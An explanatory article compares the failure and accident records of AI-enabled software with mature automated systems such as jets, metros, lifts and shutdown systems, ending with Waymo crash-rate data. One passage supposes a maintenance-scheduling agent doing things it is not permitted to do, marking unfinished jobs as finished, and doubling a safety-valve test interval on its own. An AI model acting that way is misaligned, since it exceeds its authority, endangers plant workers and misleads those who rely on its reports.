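# Reliability and accidents of AI-enabled software compared with mature automated systems

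## What reliability, failure and accident mean

Reliability is the ability of a system to keep doing its job correctly under stated conditions. Engineers have studied it for decades in automation that people's lives depend on, such as flight controls, the emergency shutdown systems of chemical plants, driverless metros and the software inside medical devices. Over the past fifteen years or so, companies have put AI-enabled software into cars, hospitals and offices. Some parts of this software learn their behaviour from large sets of examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Measuring whether it fails more often than the older automation, or in different ways, requires clear definitions, because different branches of engineering use "failure", "error" and "safe" in different senses.

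### From fault to accident

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, which mean much the same thing in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers stops being correct. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error.

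Suppose a tank in a chemical plant must never go above 12 bar, and a computer is meant to close the feed valve at that limit, but a programmer typed 15 instead of 12. The wrong number is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years because the tank normally runs at 8 bar. When the pressure climbs to 13 bar, the computer's memory holds "normal" where it should hold "shut down", which is an error. The feed valve therefore stays open, which is a failure. If the tank bursts and injures somebody, that is an accident, meaning an unintended event that causes injury, death, damage or comparable loss. If a spring-loaded relief valve lets the gas out first, there has been a failure but no accident.

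The chain can stop at any link. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never cause a failure, because another part of the system compensates for them or the program overwrites the wrong value before using it. The chain also repeats at every scale, because a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. If an image-recognition program mislabels two pictures in a hundred, the system that contains it may fail at a very different rate, depending on what else can catch the mistakes.

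On this account, a system fails when it does not do what it is for, even if it meets its specification (the written description of what it must do). If the plant's engineers had mistakenly specified 15 bar, the programmer would have copied the figure and the shutdown would have passed every test. It would still have failed at 13 bar, and the fault would have been in the specification. People often recognise this kind of failure only from its consequences, and they can reasonably disagree about whether it was a failure.

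(Aviation has its own usage. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance on certifying large airplanes, an "error" is a mistake by a person, such as a pilot, a mechanic or a designer. That puts it much closer to a fault.)

### Reliability and safety

Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences. The two can conflict. A shutdown system that closes the valve once a month for no reason is unreliable, but nobody gets hurt. Designers take advantage of this by building fail-safe systems, whose likely failures are harmless. For example, a spring closes the valve when the pressure sensor loses power.

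The trick needs a harmless state to fall into. A chemical plant can usually stop, and so can a metro train. An airliner at cruising height cannot, so its controls have to go on working after something has broken. The FAA accordingly tells manufacturers to assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however improbable that is, and to make sure that the result is not catastrophic. (Confusingly, this also goes by the name of fail-safe design.)

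A reliable system can still be dangerous. The textbook chapter *Safety* borrows an example from Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety. Thicker walls make a gas tank more reliable because it is less likely to burst. But if it does burst, it may do so at a much higher pressure and explode more violently. A thinner tank with a relief valve is safer, even though its walls are less reliable.

Accidents also happen when every component works as specified. The parts may interact in ways nobody foresaw, the designers may have assumed something false about the world, or people may use the system outside its operating domain, the stated conditions in which it should work. The car industry has a separate standard for such hazards, ISO 21448. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), it covers foreseeable misuse and systems that operate as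 intended but encounter situations beyond their capabilities.

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so a safe system may still carry some risk. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, objects that this ties safety to whatever a society currently tolerates. By Ladkin's figures, more than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads and people kept driving, so German roads were safe by this definition. The objection seems right as far as it goes, but the definition does allow one to estimate a risk and compare it with a target.

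### Random and systematic failures

A random failure happens when something physical wears out or breaks, such as a valve that corrodes and sticks. Nobody can predict the day it will stick, though the rate may be fairly steady across thousands of similar valves. A systematic failure comes from a flaw in requirements, design or training, such as the set point of 15 bar, and recurs whenever the same conditions do. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on workplace health and safety, lists several triggers for systematic failures, including a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition, wrong or missing sensor readings and mistaken entries by operators.

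Random and systematic failures need different defences. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recommends reliable hardware, redundancy and regular testing against random failures. For systematic failures, it recommends diversity, which means doing the same job with different technology, and disciplined management of the whole process, from hazard analysis to later modifications. A second identical valve helps when the first one corrodes, but a second computer does not help if it has the same wrong number in its memory as the first.

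Software does not physically wear out. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software reliability is in a sense meaningless, because a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and any faults are present from the start. But a program in service receives unpredictable inputs, and occasionally one triggers a fault, so from the outside its failures look as random as those of a mechanical part such as a valve.

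The mathematics is short. If a program receives $K$ inputs an hour and fails on each with a small constant probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure within $t$ hours is

$$P(t) = 1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1-e^{-Kpt}$$

which is also the formula for a part that breaks at a constant rate of $Kp$ per hour. A control program that takes ten readings a second handles 36,000 an hour. If it gets one reading in a million wrong, which sounds excellent, it fails about once every 28 hours. To bring the chance of failure over a ten-hour flight down to one in a billion, Butler and Finelli calculate that $p$ must be about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$, or fewer than three wrong answers in a million billion.

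This assumes that $p$ stays constant and that each input is an independent draw. But $p$ will change if the surroundings change, and inputs can be closely related. Ten pictures taken within a second by a fixed camera are nearly identical, so a program that gets one wrong will probably get the others wrong too, and its failures will cluster together. A program's failure rate therefore depends on its surroundings as well as the program itself, and a good record in one place may not carry over to another.

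Most of the faults left in large, complex software are what Avižienis and colleagues call elusive. They become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, which engineers struggle to reproduce. This was true of conventional software, which programmers write as explicit instructions, long before software included trained components.

### Units and targets

A shutdown system is idle nearly all the time, so it makes more sense to measure whether it acts when the pressure rises than how often it fails per hour. For safety systems that have to act no more than once a year, HSE uses the probability of failure on demand. For systems that act more often or all the time, it uses the failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by hours of operation. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range for both measures, and counts only dangerous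 failures.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The National Academies suggest, as rough examples, SIL 1 for traffic lights at a junction and SIL 4 for an aircraft's electronic flight controls.

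Engineers can calculate such a figure from how often the tank's valve sticks and how often it is tested. Suppose it sticks unnoticed at a rate $\lambda$ of two per million hours, and technicians test it once a year, so the interval $T$ between tests is 8,760 hours. A valve that sticks stays stuck for half a year on average before the next test. The chance that it is stuck when the pressure rises is therefore about $\lambda T/2$, or 0.009, which falls within SIL 2. This calculation doesn't cover systematic failures such as the programmer's 15 bar. For those, IEC 61508 relies on prescribed methods of design, programming and checking, which get stricter at each higher level, rather than on a measured rate.

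In aviation, a catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Regulators require each such condition to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA explains as not expected to occur in the entire operational life of all airplanes of that type. The numerical target is one in a billion per flight hour, averaged over the life of the fleet. A thousand airplanes flying 60,000 hours each make 60 million hours, so at that rate the expected number of occurrences of any one condition is 0.06. Butler and Finelli put the threshold of ultra-high reliability at one failure in ten million hours. The aviation target is a hundred times stricter, and far beyond what any practical amount of testing can confirm.

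### Three systems in one plant

The pressure shutdown is a mature automated system. Its task is fixed and can be described in one sentence, operators have long field experience with the type, the standards are settled, and investigators routinely look into accidents. It can still go wrong in a small number of ways, most of which engineers know. The sensor can drift, the valve can stick or close when it should not, or someone may have chosen the wrong limit.

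A camera over a cutting machine elsewhere in the plant is connected to software that stops the blade when a person comes near. The part that recognises people is a trained component, which means its behaviour comes from data and not from written rules. Its developers gave it many images, each with a label such as "person" or "no person", and an algorithm adjusted it until its outputs mostly matched the labels. One trained component performing one function is enough to make the whole program AI-enabled software, even if the rest, including the rule "if person, stop blade", is conventional.

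Like any sensor, the camera can break or its lens can get dirty. It can also fail when nothing is broken or dirty, by reporting "no person" when somebody is crouching in a grey coat. This failure is systematic because the same image will produce the same mistake, but there is no wrong number for a programmer to find. There is no proper specification either, because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are people. *Safety* concludes that engineers should treat every trained model as an unreliable component and build the system to withstand its mistakes. False alarms are harmless here until the workers get tired of them and switch the camera off.

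The third system is an agent that schedules maintenance. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools and changing files, accounts or other systems. This one reads fault reports, looks up procedures, orders parts, books technicians and updates the records. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes how a similar system can fail. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, its language model (a program trained on text) presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it. The resulting action is wrong, though no single component seems to have failed. An agent may also do things it isn't permitted to do, mark a job as finished when it isn't, or handle the same request differently on another day.

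The agent can even make the oldest system in the plant less reliable without touching it. If the agent moves the valve test from every year to every second year to save technicians' time, $T$ doubles, the probability of failure on demand rises from 0.009 to 0.018, and the shutdown drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1. Nobody will notice the change until the pressure rises, because nothing has broken.

### Counting failures and comparing them

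Which events are recorded depends first on definitions. In November 2007, an Airbus A340 from Madrid landed hard at Quito, overran the runway and was damaged so badly that it was scrapped. This is an aircraft accident under US law, where substantial damage to the aircraft is enough, but Ladkin notes that it is not even a "hazardous event" under IEC 61508, because nobody was harmed.

Measuring reliability also requires knowing the exposure, which is the number of hours, miles, flights or tasks over which the failures occurred. Without it, a count of incidents can't be turned into a rate and is of little use. Pan and colleagues show this with reports from companies testing driverless cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The events are disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode, not crashes. Waymo reported 224, the most of the four companies in the data, and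 Zoox reported 58. But Waymo's cars had driven much further, and its rate was the lowest of the four, at 0.083 disengagements per thousand miles. Zoox's rate was 0.593, about seven times as high. These rates still need to be compared with caution, because a disengagement count misses any dangerous moment in which nobody took over, and the companies may have driven on different kinds of road.

Failure rates are even harder to estimate for agents. Their exposure could sensibly be measured in hours spent on tasks or the number of times an agent uses a tool, but Pan and colleagues find no field repository that records agents' failures together with their exposure. Collections of incident reports can show what kinds of failure occur, but not how often.

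Even with good failure rates, the hardest problem would remain, because the old and new systems differ in technology, age, task and regulation all at once. Suppose the shutdown system fails on one demand in a hundred and the agent gets one job in twenty wrong. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap, not just the use of trained parts instead of written rules. Engineers have had decades to find and remove the faults of shutdown systems, and the worst designs have gone out of use, while the agent may be a few months old. Closing a valve at 12 bar is also a far narrower task than planning a year's maintenance. Regulation affects both the failures themselves and the chance that anyone records them, so a lightly regulated system can look better than it is because nobody had to report its failures.

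None of the four is a proxy for the others. A conventional program that went into service last week is not mature, and a mature system could one day include a trained component. The most informative comparisons hold some of the differences constant. For example, they compare a trained and a conventional component doing the same job under the same rules, or today's agents with now-old automation in its early years.

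## Accident records of mature automated systems

Commercial jets probably have the best-documented accident record of any mature automated system. Autopilots, warning systems and flight-control computers have flown for decades, official investigators examine the serious accidents, and manufacturers publish the numbers of flights and crashes. But the published rates also reflect the effects of pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and weather. Assessing the automation itself requires determining whether it caused each accident, had nothing to do with it, or was meant to prevent it.

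### One year of jet accidents

In 2025, Western-built jets for more than 40 passengers made 35.2 million flights and had three fatal accidents, or 0.09 per million flights, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026). Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists the same three accidents in 33.1 million departures and 78.3 million flight hours, which is one fatal accident from any cause per 26 million hours. Three accidents are too few to support firm conclusions, and the average rate from 1959 to 2025 was much higher, with 645 fatal accidents in 1,969 million hours, or one per 3 million hours.

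The number of flights is a better measure of exposure to aviation accidents than hours flown. Boeing estimates that cruising takes up 57% of a 90-minute flight and landing 1%, but from 2016 to 2025 cruising accounted for 10% of fatal accidents and landing for 35%. A ten-hour flight is therefore much less than ten times as dangerous as a one-hour flight. The autopilot does most of the flying during cruise, but this can't fully explain the low share of accidents, because there are also very few obstacles at 35,000 feet.

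The three accidents do not include the year's worst crash, that of Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 that lost engine thrust shortly after takeoff from Ahmedabad in June 2025. The crash killed 260 people. Both manufacturers leave out crashes whose cause is officially undetermined, so Boeing's table of losses by aircraft type still shows none for the 787. In November 2026, India's government told the Supreme Court that the investigation was nearly finished, according to Hindustan Times' *Air India crash probe at ‘fag end’, Centre tells Supreme Court* (2026). EgyptAir flight 804 crashed in 2016, but Boeing added it to the statistics only recently, after an international panel changed its category from "unknown" to "fire".

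Unlike Airbus, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counts flight 171. newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026) gives IATA's totals for 2025 as eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths in 38.7 million flights. That is 0.21 fatal accidents per million flights, more than twice Airbus's rate. Including flight 171 would raise Airbus's rate only to 0.11, so most of the difference must come from the range of aircraft and events that IATA includes.

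Boeing describes each of the 36 accidents of 2025, fatal or not, in a line or two. Ten were tail strikes, in which the tail scrapes the runway, and others involved ground vehicles, swans, hail and lightning. Only three descriptions mention an automatic system. In one, a 787 strayed from its altitude after the autopilot disconnected, and somebody was seriously injured. In the other two, an airplane responded to an alert from its collision-avoidance system, and the manoeuvre seriously injured somebody on board. The system may well have worked as intended in both cases. Such short descriptions can leave out a contribution from automation, but the ten-year figures also suggest that automation plays a small part. Of the 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025, five fall into the categories for failed systems or components, and two of those five were engine failures.

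### Four generations of jets

Airbus sorts jets into four generations, largely by the automation they carry, and averages each generation's accident rate over ten years because the rate fluctuates from year to year. It ends the series for the two oldest generations once they were making too few flights to give a meaningful rate. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair.

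| Generation | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights | Hull losses per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots, dials and gauges | 2.45 | 4.48 | about 1981 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttle | 1.11 | 3.24 | about 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 0.44 | 2025 |
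| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with flight-envelope protection | 0.04 | 0.10 | 2025 |

The fatal accident rate is about 60 times lower in the last row than in the first, but the rows cover different decades. Airlines began training crews to work together in the 1980s, and formal safety management followed. Airbus partly credits regulation, training and safety culture for the decline. Only generations 3 and 4 can be compared over the same ten years, and generation 4's rate is about three times lower.

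The counts behind these rates are small. Airbus's totals imply that generation 4 jets made about 160 million flights in the ten years to 2025, so a rate of 0.04 means roughly six fatal accidents. Counting Flight 171 would bring the total to seven and barely change the rate.

### The effect of fly-by-wire

In older jets, cables and hydraulics connect the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire jet, the controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces. The computers can therefore block a command that would take the aircraft outside its flight envelope, the range of speeds and angles at which it can fly safely. For example, they stop the nose from rising further when the wings are about to lose lift.

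This ought to prevent loss of control in flight, which was the largest category of fatal accidents over the past 20 years. Airbus finds that the rate of such accidents is 91% lower in generation 4 than in generation 3. Generation 4 had no fatal ones in the ten years to 2025, though it had some before that, including Air France 447 in 2009. Generation 3 introduced better navigation and terrain warnings. Fatal crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground under control are 87% less common in that generation than in generation 2.

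The 91% is hard to take at face value. The definition of loss of control that Airbus uses excludes accidents primarily due to a system failure, so a crash caused by a flight-control computer could be counted in another category without reducing the apparent benefit of fly-by-wire. The line between categories is also unclear. Boeing's regional tables put the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 in different categories, although the same automatic function contributed to both.

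The other problem is that generation 3 is a mixed group, with many old designs that now fly cargo or belong to poorer airlines. Boeing's figures by type allow a fairer comparison. The 737-600 to -900 series, a generation 3 design from the late 1990s without fly-by-wire, has had 0.08 fatal hull losses per million departures over its whole life. The original A320 family, the first generation 4 jets, has had 0.07. The rates for all hull losses, fatal or not, are 0.16 for the 737s and 0.17 for the A320s. These direct competitors do the same work and have practically the same record. The older 737-300 to -500 series, also generation 3, has a fatal hull loss rate of 0.27.

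The A320's average includes its difficult first decade, and a real reduction in one kind of accident can disappear in a total that covers every kind. Comparison with a kind of accident that fly-by-wire does less to prevent gives a crude estimate of its effect. Accidents in which a jet runs off the runway are 60% less common in generation 4 than in generation 3. Airbus partly credits new technology, but its own overrun-warning system is on only 18% of the world's fleet, so much of the fall probably comes from other causes, such as newer aircraft and better-run airlines. If the same background improvement applied to loss of control, it would cut the rate to 40% of the generation 3 level. The actual rate is 9% of that level, which leaves a further reduction by a factor of about four to attribute to fly-by-wire, still a large effect for automation acting as a protection.

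### New aircraft and ageing ones

Technology that now has an excellent record often started with a worse one. *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2016* (Airbus, 2017), an earlier edition of the same statistics, put the ten-year fatal accident rate at 0.09 per million flights for generation 4 and 0.19 for generation 3. Nine years later the rates were 0.04 and 0.14, and generation 4's advantage in loss-of-control accidents had grown from 75% to 91%. The basic technology of each generation stayed the same, so most of the improvement must have come from newer models within each generation, experience, training and luck.

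Accident rates for the earliest years are harder to assess. Airbus starts each generation's series in its tenth year of service, which for generation 4 is 1997. Boeing describes dramatic improvements in the fatal accident rate during the first decade of the jet age, but few jets were flying then. If a new type makes 100,000 flights in its first year and one of them crashes, its rate is ten per million, whatever the quality of the design. *Are new airliners less safe than older*, a question on Aviation Stack Exchange, describes a 2014 chart from the insurer Allianz in which the newest types had a higher accident rate than the two previous generations for the first year or two and a lower one afterwards. The same caution applies to that chart.

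Individual accidents make it more plausible that the early problems were real. In January 1992 an Airbus A320, a type that had been in service for less than four years, flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Nothing had broken. French investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as 3,300 feet per minute. The two settings looked much alike on the display, but how serious this weakness was became clear only after the crash. Airbus later changed the display.

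Accident rates can also rise as a system ages, even if its design is thoroughly understood. The lowest rate for Generation 2 jets was about 0.7 fatal accidents per million flights. Their ten-year rate was 1.11 around 2008 and 1.86 in 2016, when only 468 remained in service and made about 200,000 flights a year. The later figures rest on few accidents, but the likeliest explanation is still that the remaining jets had moved to poorer operators and more difficult airports.

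### Metros and train control

Metros are much easier to automate than aircraft because the trains run on their own track in a fixed order and can stop when something goes wrong. Automatic train control divides the track into sections, detects which ones are occupied, and lowers the speed limit for following trains to zero before they reach an occupied section.

The train detection system is designed to be fail-safe. A transmitter sends a signal through the rails to a receiver, and a train's wheels short-circuit it. If the receiver gets no signal, the system treats the section as occupied, so a dead transmitter or a broken wire stops the trains. Despite this design, the system failed to detect a stopped train near Fort Totten station in Washington on 22 June 2009. Faulty electronic modules produced a stray signal that reached the receiver without passing through the rails and looked like the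 signal for an empty section. The system therefore kept sending speed commands to the train behind. That train's operator braked on seeing the stopped train but could not avoid a collision, which killed nine people, including the operator.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and blamed both the modules and the transit authority. After two trains nearly collided under the river near Rosslyn station in 2005, engineers developed a better test for the track circuits, but the board found that the authority never put the test into routine use across the network. Automation was clearly a cause of this accident, even though the system had been in service for decades.

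Unlike the trains at Fort Totten, which had operators on board, some metros and similar lines have run without drivers since the early 1980s. Their accidents are rare enough to discuss individually. In Yokohama in 2019, a wire that carried the direction signal broke, and a driverless train left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, two trains collided on a line that normally runs without drivers, injuring more than 200 people, but a driver was operating one of the trains by hand. Automation was a cause only in Yokohama. Without the number of train-hours, these cases do not give an accident rate, so they cannot support a claim that driverless metros are some number of times safer than other metros.

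### Lifts and industrial robots

Lifts are a familiar kind of driverless vehicle. *Deaths and Injuries Involving Elevators and Escalators* (McCann and Zaleski, 2006) estimated that lifts and escalators killed about 30 people a year in the United States, with lifts responsible for almost 90% of the deaths. Nearly half of the dead were people working on or near the equipment, such as mechanics in the shaft. A common industry estimate is that Americans take 18 billion lift rides a year, which would put passenger deaths at about one per billion rides. The number of rides is rough, and the deaths include all accidents, such as falls into an open shaft, whether or not the controls had failed.

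Industrial robots kill even fewer people. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in 26 years of official records. In most cases, a stationary robot moving under its own power struck and killed a worker, often during maintenance. The robot was frequently moving as programmed, and the failure was in letting someone stand within its reach while the power was on.

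The figure of 41 deaths is not adjusted for exposure. The number of robots grew a great deal over the period, and the best measure of exposure would be the hours that people spent within reach of a moving robot. For most of those years, factories kept those hours close to zero by putting robots in cages. The low death toll therefore reflects the cages much more than how robots behave around people, and it would be a poor guide to the safety of a robot that shares a room with them.

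### Reactor and plant shutdown systems

Failures of shutdown systems show up as accidents that the systems should have stopped. A reactor protection system monitors temperature, pressure, neutron levels and other readings, and drops the control rods into the reactor when a reading passes its limit. In February 1983, the system at Salem, a nuclear plant in New Jersey, signaled a shutdown, but both circuit breakers that should have released the rods stuck. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later, and there was no accident. The same failure had happened three days earlier, but nobody had noticed. The breakers had not been properly maintained.

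Salem's protection system was not digital, but digital ones generally still depend on breakers or similar hardware for the final step. The failure rate of digital systems is hard to estimate because they rarely have to act. US reactors now average less than one unplanned automatic shutdown a year. Even if digital systems had met a thousand real demands without failure, this would show with 95% confidence only that they fail less than about once in 330 demands, which is well short of SIL 3.

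The chemical and oil industries have thousands of shutdown systems, and much is known about how they fail but not about how often. *A Practical Approach to Preventing Systematic Error* (Roche and Summers, 2019) reconstructs the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot north of London in December 2005. The gauge on a petrol tank stuck during filling. The operator normally stopped the flow when an alarm sounded, but all three level alarms took their reading from the stuck gauge, so none sounded. A separate switch should have closed the inlet valves, but it did not work because maintenance staff had not refitted a lock on its test arm. They did not understand that the switch needed the lock to work.

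Petrol poured out of the roof vents for about 40 minutes and formed a cloud covering about eight hectares. The explosion injured 43 people, and the total losses may have reached £1 billion. The gauge had already stuck 14 times in the three and a half months before. Roche and Summers checked the site against a list of 61 conditions that make maintenance errors more likely and found 28 of them in the published accounts. The 14 earlier gauge failures would have been a clear warning at the time, but the 28 conditions were identified after the disaster, when people tend to find what they are looking for.

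### Medical devices

Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into a patient's bloodstream at a set rate, have a much weaker record, even though their task is fixed and they have been used for decades. From 2005 to 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving pumps, and manufacturers recalled pumps 87 times. The FDA found that many of the problems came from design and engineering, including software faults. On some pumps, one key press could register twice, so a nurse who entered 10 might get 100.

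Surgical robots are a slightly different case, because a surgeon controls the instruments from a console and the machine operates with very little autonomy. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 10,624 reports that the FDA received from 2000 to 2013. Of these, 8,061 described malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. Broken or burnt pieces of instruments fell into patients, electricity arced from the tools, and instruments moved when they should not have. There were about 83 injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations, and this rate did not clearly fall over the years.

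The surgical figure is far higher than aviation's 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights, but it includes injuries, and the patients were already ill. A report to the FDA also does not establish that the device caused the harm. Hospitals and manufacturers submit the reports, often with little detail, and no independent team examines most of them. Some errors make the record look worse than it is, while unreported events make it look better. No rate can be calculated from the 56,000 pump reports because there is no count of infusions. Still, long use alone did not give pumps or surgical robots a record comparable to aviation's.

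### What low rates rest on

The systems with the best records perform narrow tasks in surroundings designed for them. A lift moves up and down a closed shaft, and its doors keep people out. Factories put robots in cages, and many driverless metros have doors along the platform edge. According to the National Academies, the usual way of engineering safe systems works only if they operate in environments similar to those their designers considered. Airliners have the broadest task of the group, and they also have pilots, controllers, long runways and detailed rules about when not to fly.

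The operating environment affects accident rates even when the machines are similar. In Boeing's statistics for 2016 to 2025, airlines from North and Central America and the Caribbean had 0.19 hull losses per million departures, while airlines from western and central Africa had 11.63, about 60 times as many. The African figure comes from only six hull losses in roughly half a million departures, and nobody died in them. The fleets also differ in age. But the gap is far too large to be chance, and it is much wider than the gap between generation 3 and generation 4 aircraft.

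The failures at Fort Totten, Salem and Buncefield were all partly failures of maintenance, since each involved protective equipment whose condition nobody had checked properly. Standard advice for guarding against systematic failures includes diversity, and some industry guidance extends this to maintenance by recommending different equipment and different teams. Roche and Summers object that there is no evidence that diversity helps with the problems technicians complain about, such as unclear responsibilities and out-of-date documents, and that it could make them worse. Their objection seems right for a site like Buncefield, where the separate switch was useless because people did not understand it.

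The aviation industry also learns from failures that never become accidents, and it can correct a whole fleet at once. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots and diverted to Tampa. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that nobody was hurt, while Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025) gives 15 reported injuries. The event is not among Boeing's 36 accidents for the year, presumably because no one was injured seriously enough, but automation caused it, unlike nearly all of those 36. One of the computers that control pitch and roll had malfunctioned, and Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls.

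About 6,000 aircraft were affected, more than half of the A320 fleet. Tom's Hardware's *Data corruption hobbles Airbus fleet, firm orders immediate software fix* reports that European regulators ordered airlines to return to an earlier version of the software before the next flight, which suggests that an update had introduced the weakness. Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the change by 1 December. The repair was nearly complete about a month after one frightening descent, and it was possible because a well-tried older version existed. Investigations do not always move so fast. According to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*, IATA is concerned that late accident reports are holding back further improvements in safety.

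## Accident records of AI systems in driving and medicine

Driverless taxis and medical devices have the best-documented field records of any AI-enabled software. In the United States, companies that run automated cars must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also publishes its mileage in enough detail for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. The data on medical devices are more limited, consisting mainly of a few large trials and recall records that don't show how often the devices were used.

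### Waymo's crash rate

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes safety data comparing how often its cars crash with how often average human drivers would crash on similar streets.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
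| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

These rates imply about 183 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with more than a thousand for average drivers. Waymo's advantage is largest in collisions between vehicles at junctions (15 injury crashes against an expected 404) and in crashes that involve no other road user (2 against 72). It is much smaller in rear-end crashes, where a careful car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front but can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Waymo's 88 rear-end injury crashes, against an expected 169, make up about half of its injury crashes.

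Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of the comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered the first 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, and found significantly lower rates of injury crashes, serious-injury crashes and airbag deployments than among human drivers. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less common (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common. Waymo (2025) estimated that serious-injury crashes were 85% less common but warned that this was based on a small number of events. The estimate has since risen to 95%, based on nearly five times as many miles.

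### How the human benchmark works

Robotaxi companies must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury, while human drivers report few of their minor collisions to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Comparing all of Waymo's reported collisions with police records of human drivers' crashes would make Waymo look much worse than it is, so the company focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags.

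Waymo bases the human crash rate on police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there. It then raises the rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to police.

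That last step, dividing by 0.68, raises the benchmark by almost half. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% below it instead of 82%. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbags have no such correction, so they probably understate how often human drivers crash.

Comparisons with human drivers can also mislead if they use the wrong unit. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles, while a collision between a human driver and a Waymo involves only one crashed Waymo. Waymo's crash rate should therefore be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022, the national figures were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure makes its crash rate, relative to that of human drivers, look about 1.7 times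 as high as it is.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo chose the methods, wrote the studies and supplied the mileage. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reviewed 736 crashes of automated cars from several companies and judged only 22% serious enough for a police report. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these more serious crashes in about 50 million miles. According to Smart Cities Dive, that is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the 4.06 for human drivers. For injury crashes alone, Streetsblog USA (2026) reports a rate 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

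The two analyses agree less well on individual cities. The IIHS figures below, which Collision Repair Mag reports, cover all crashes that merit a police report, with or without injuries.

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference, Waymo | Difference, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
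| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |

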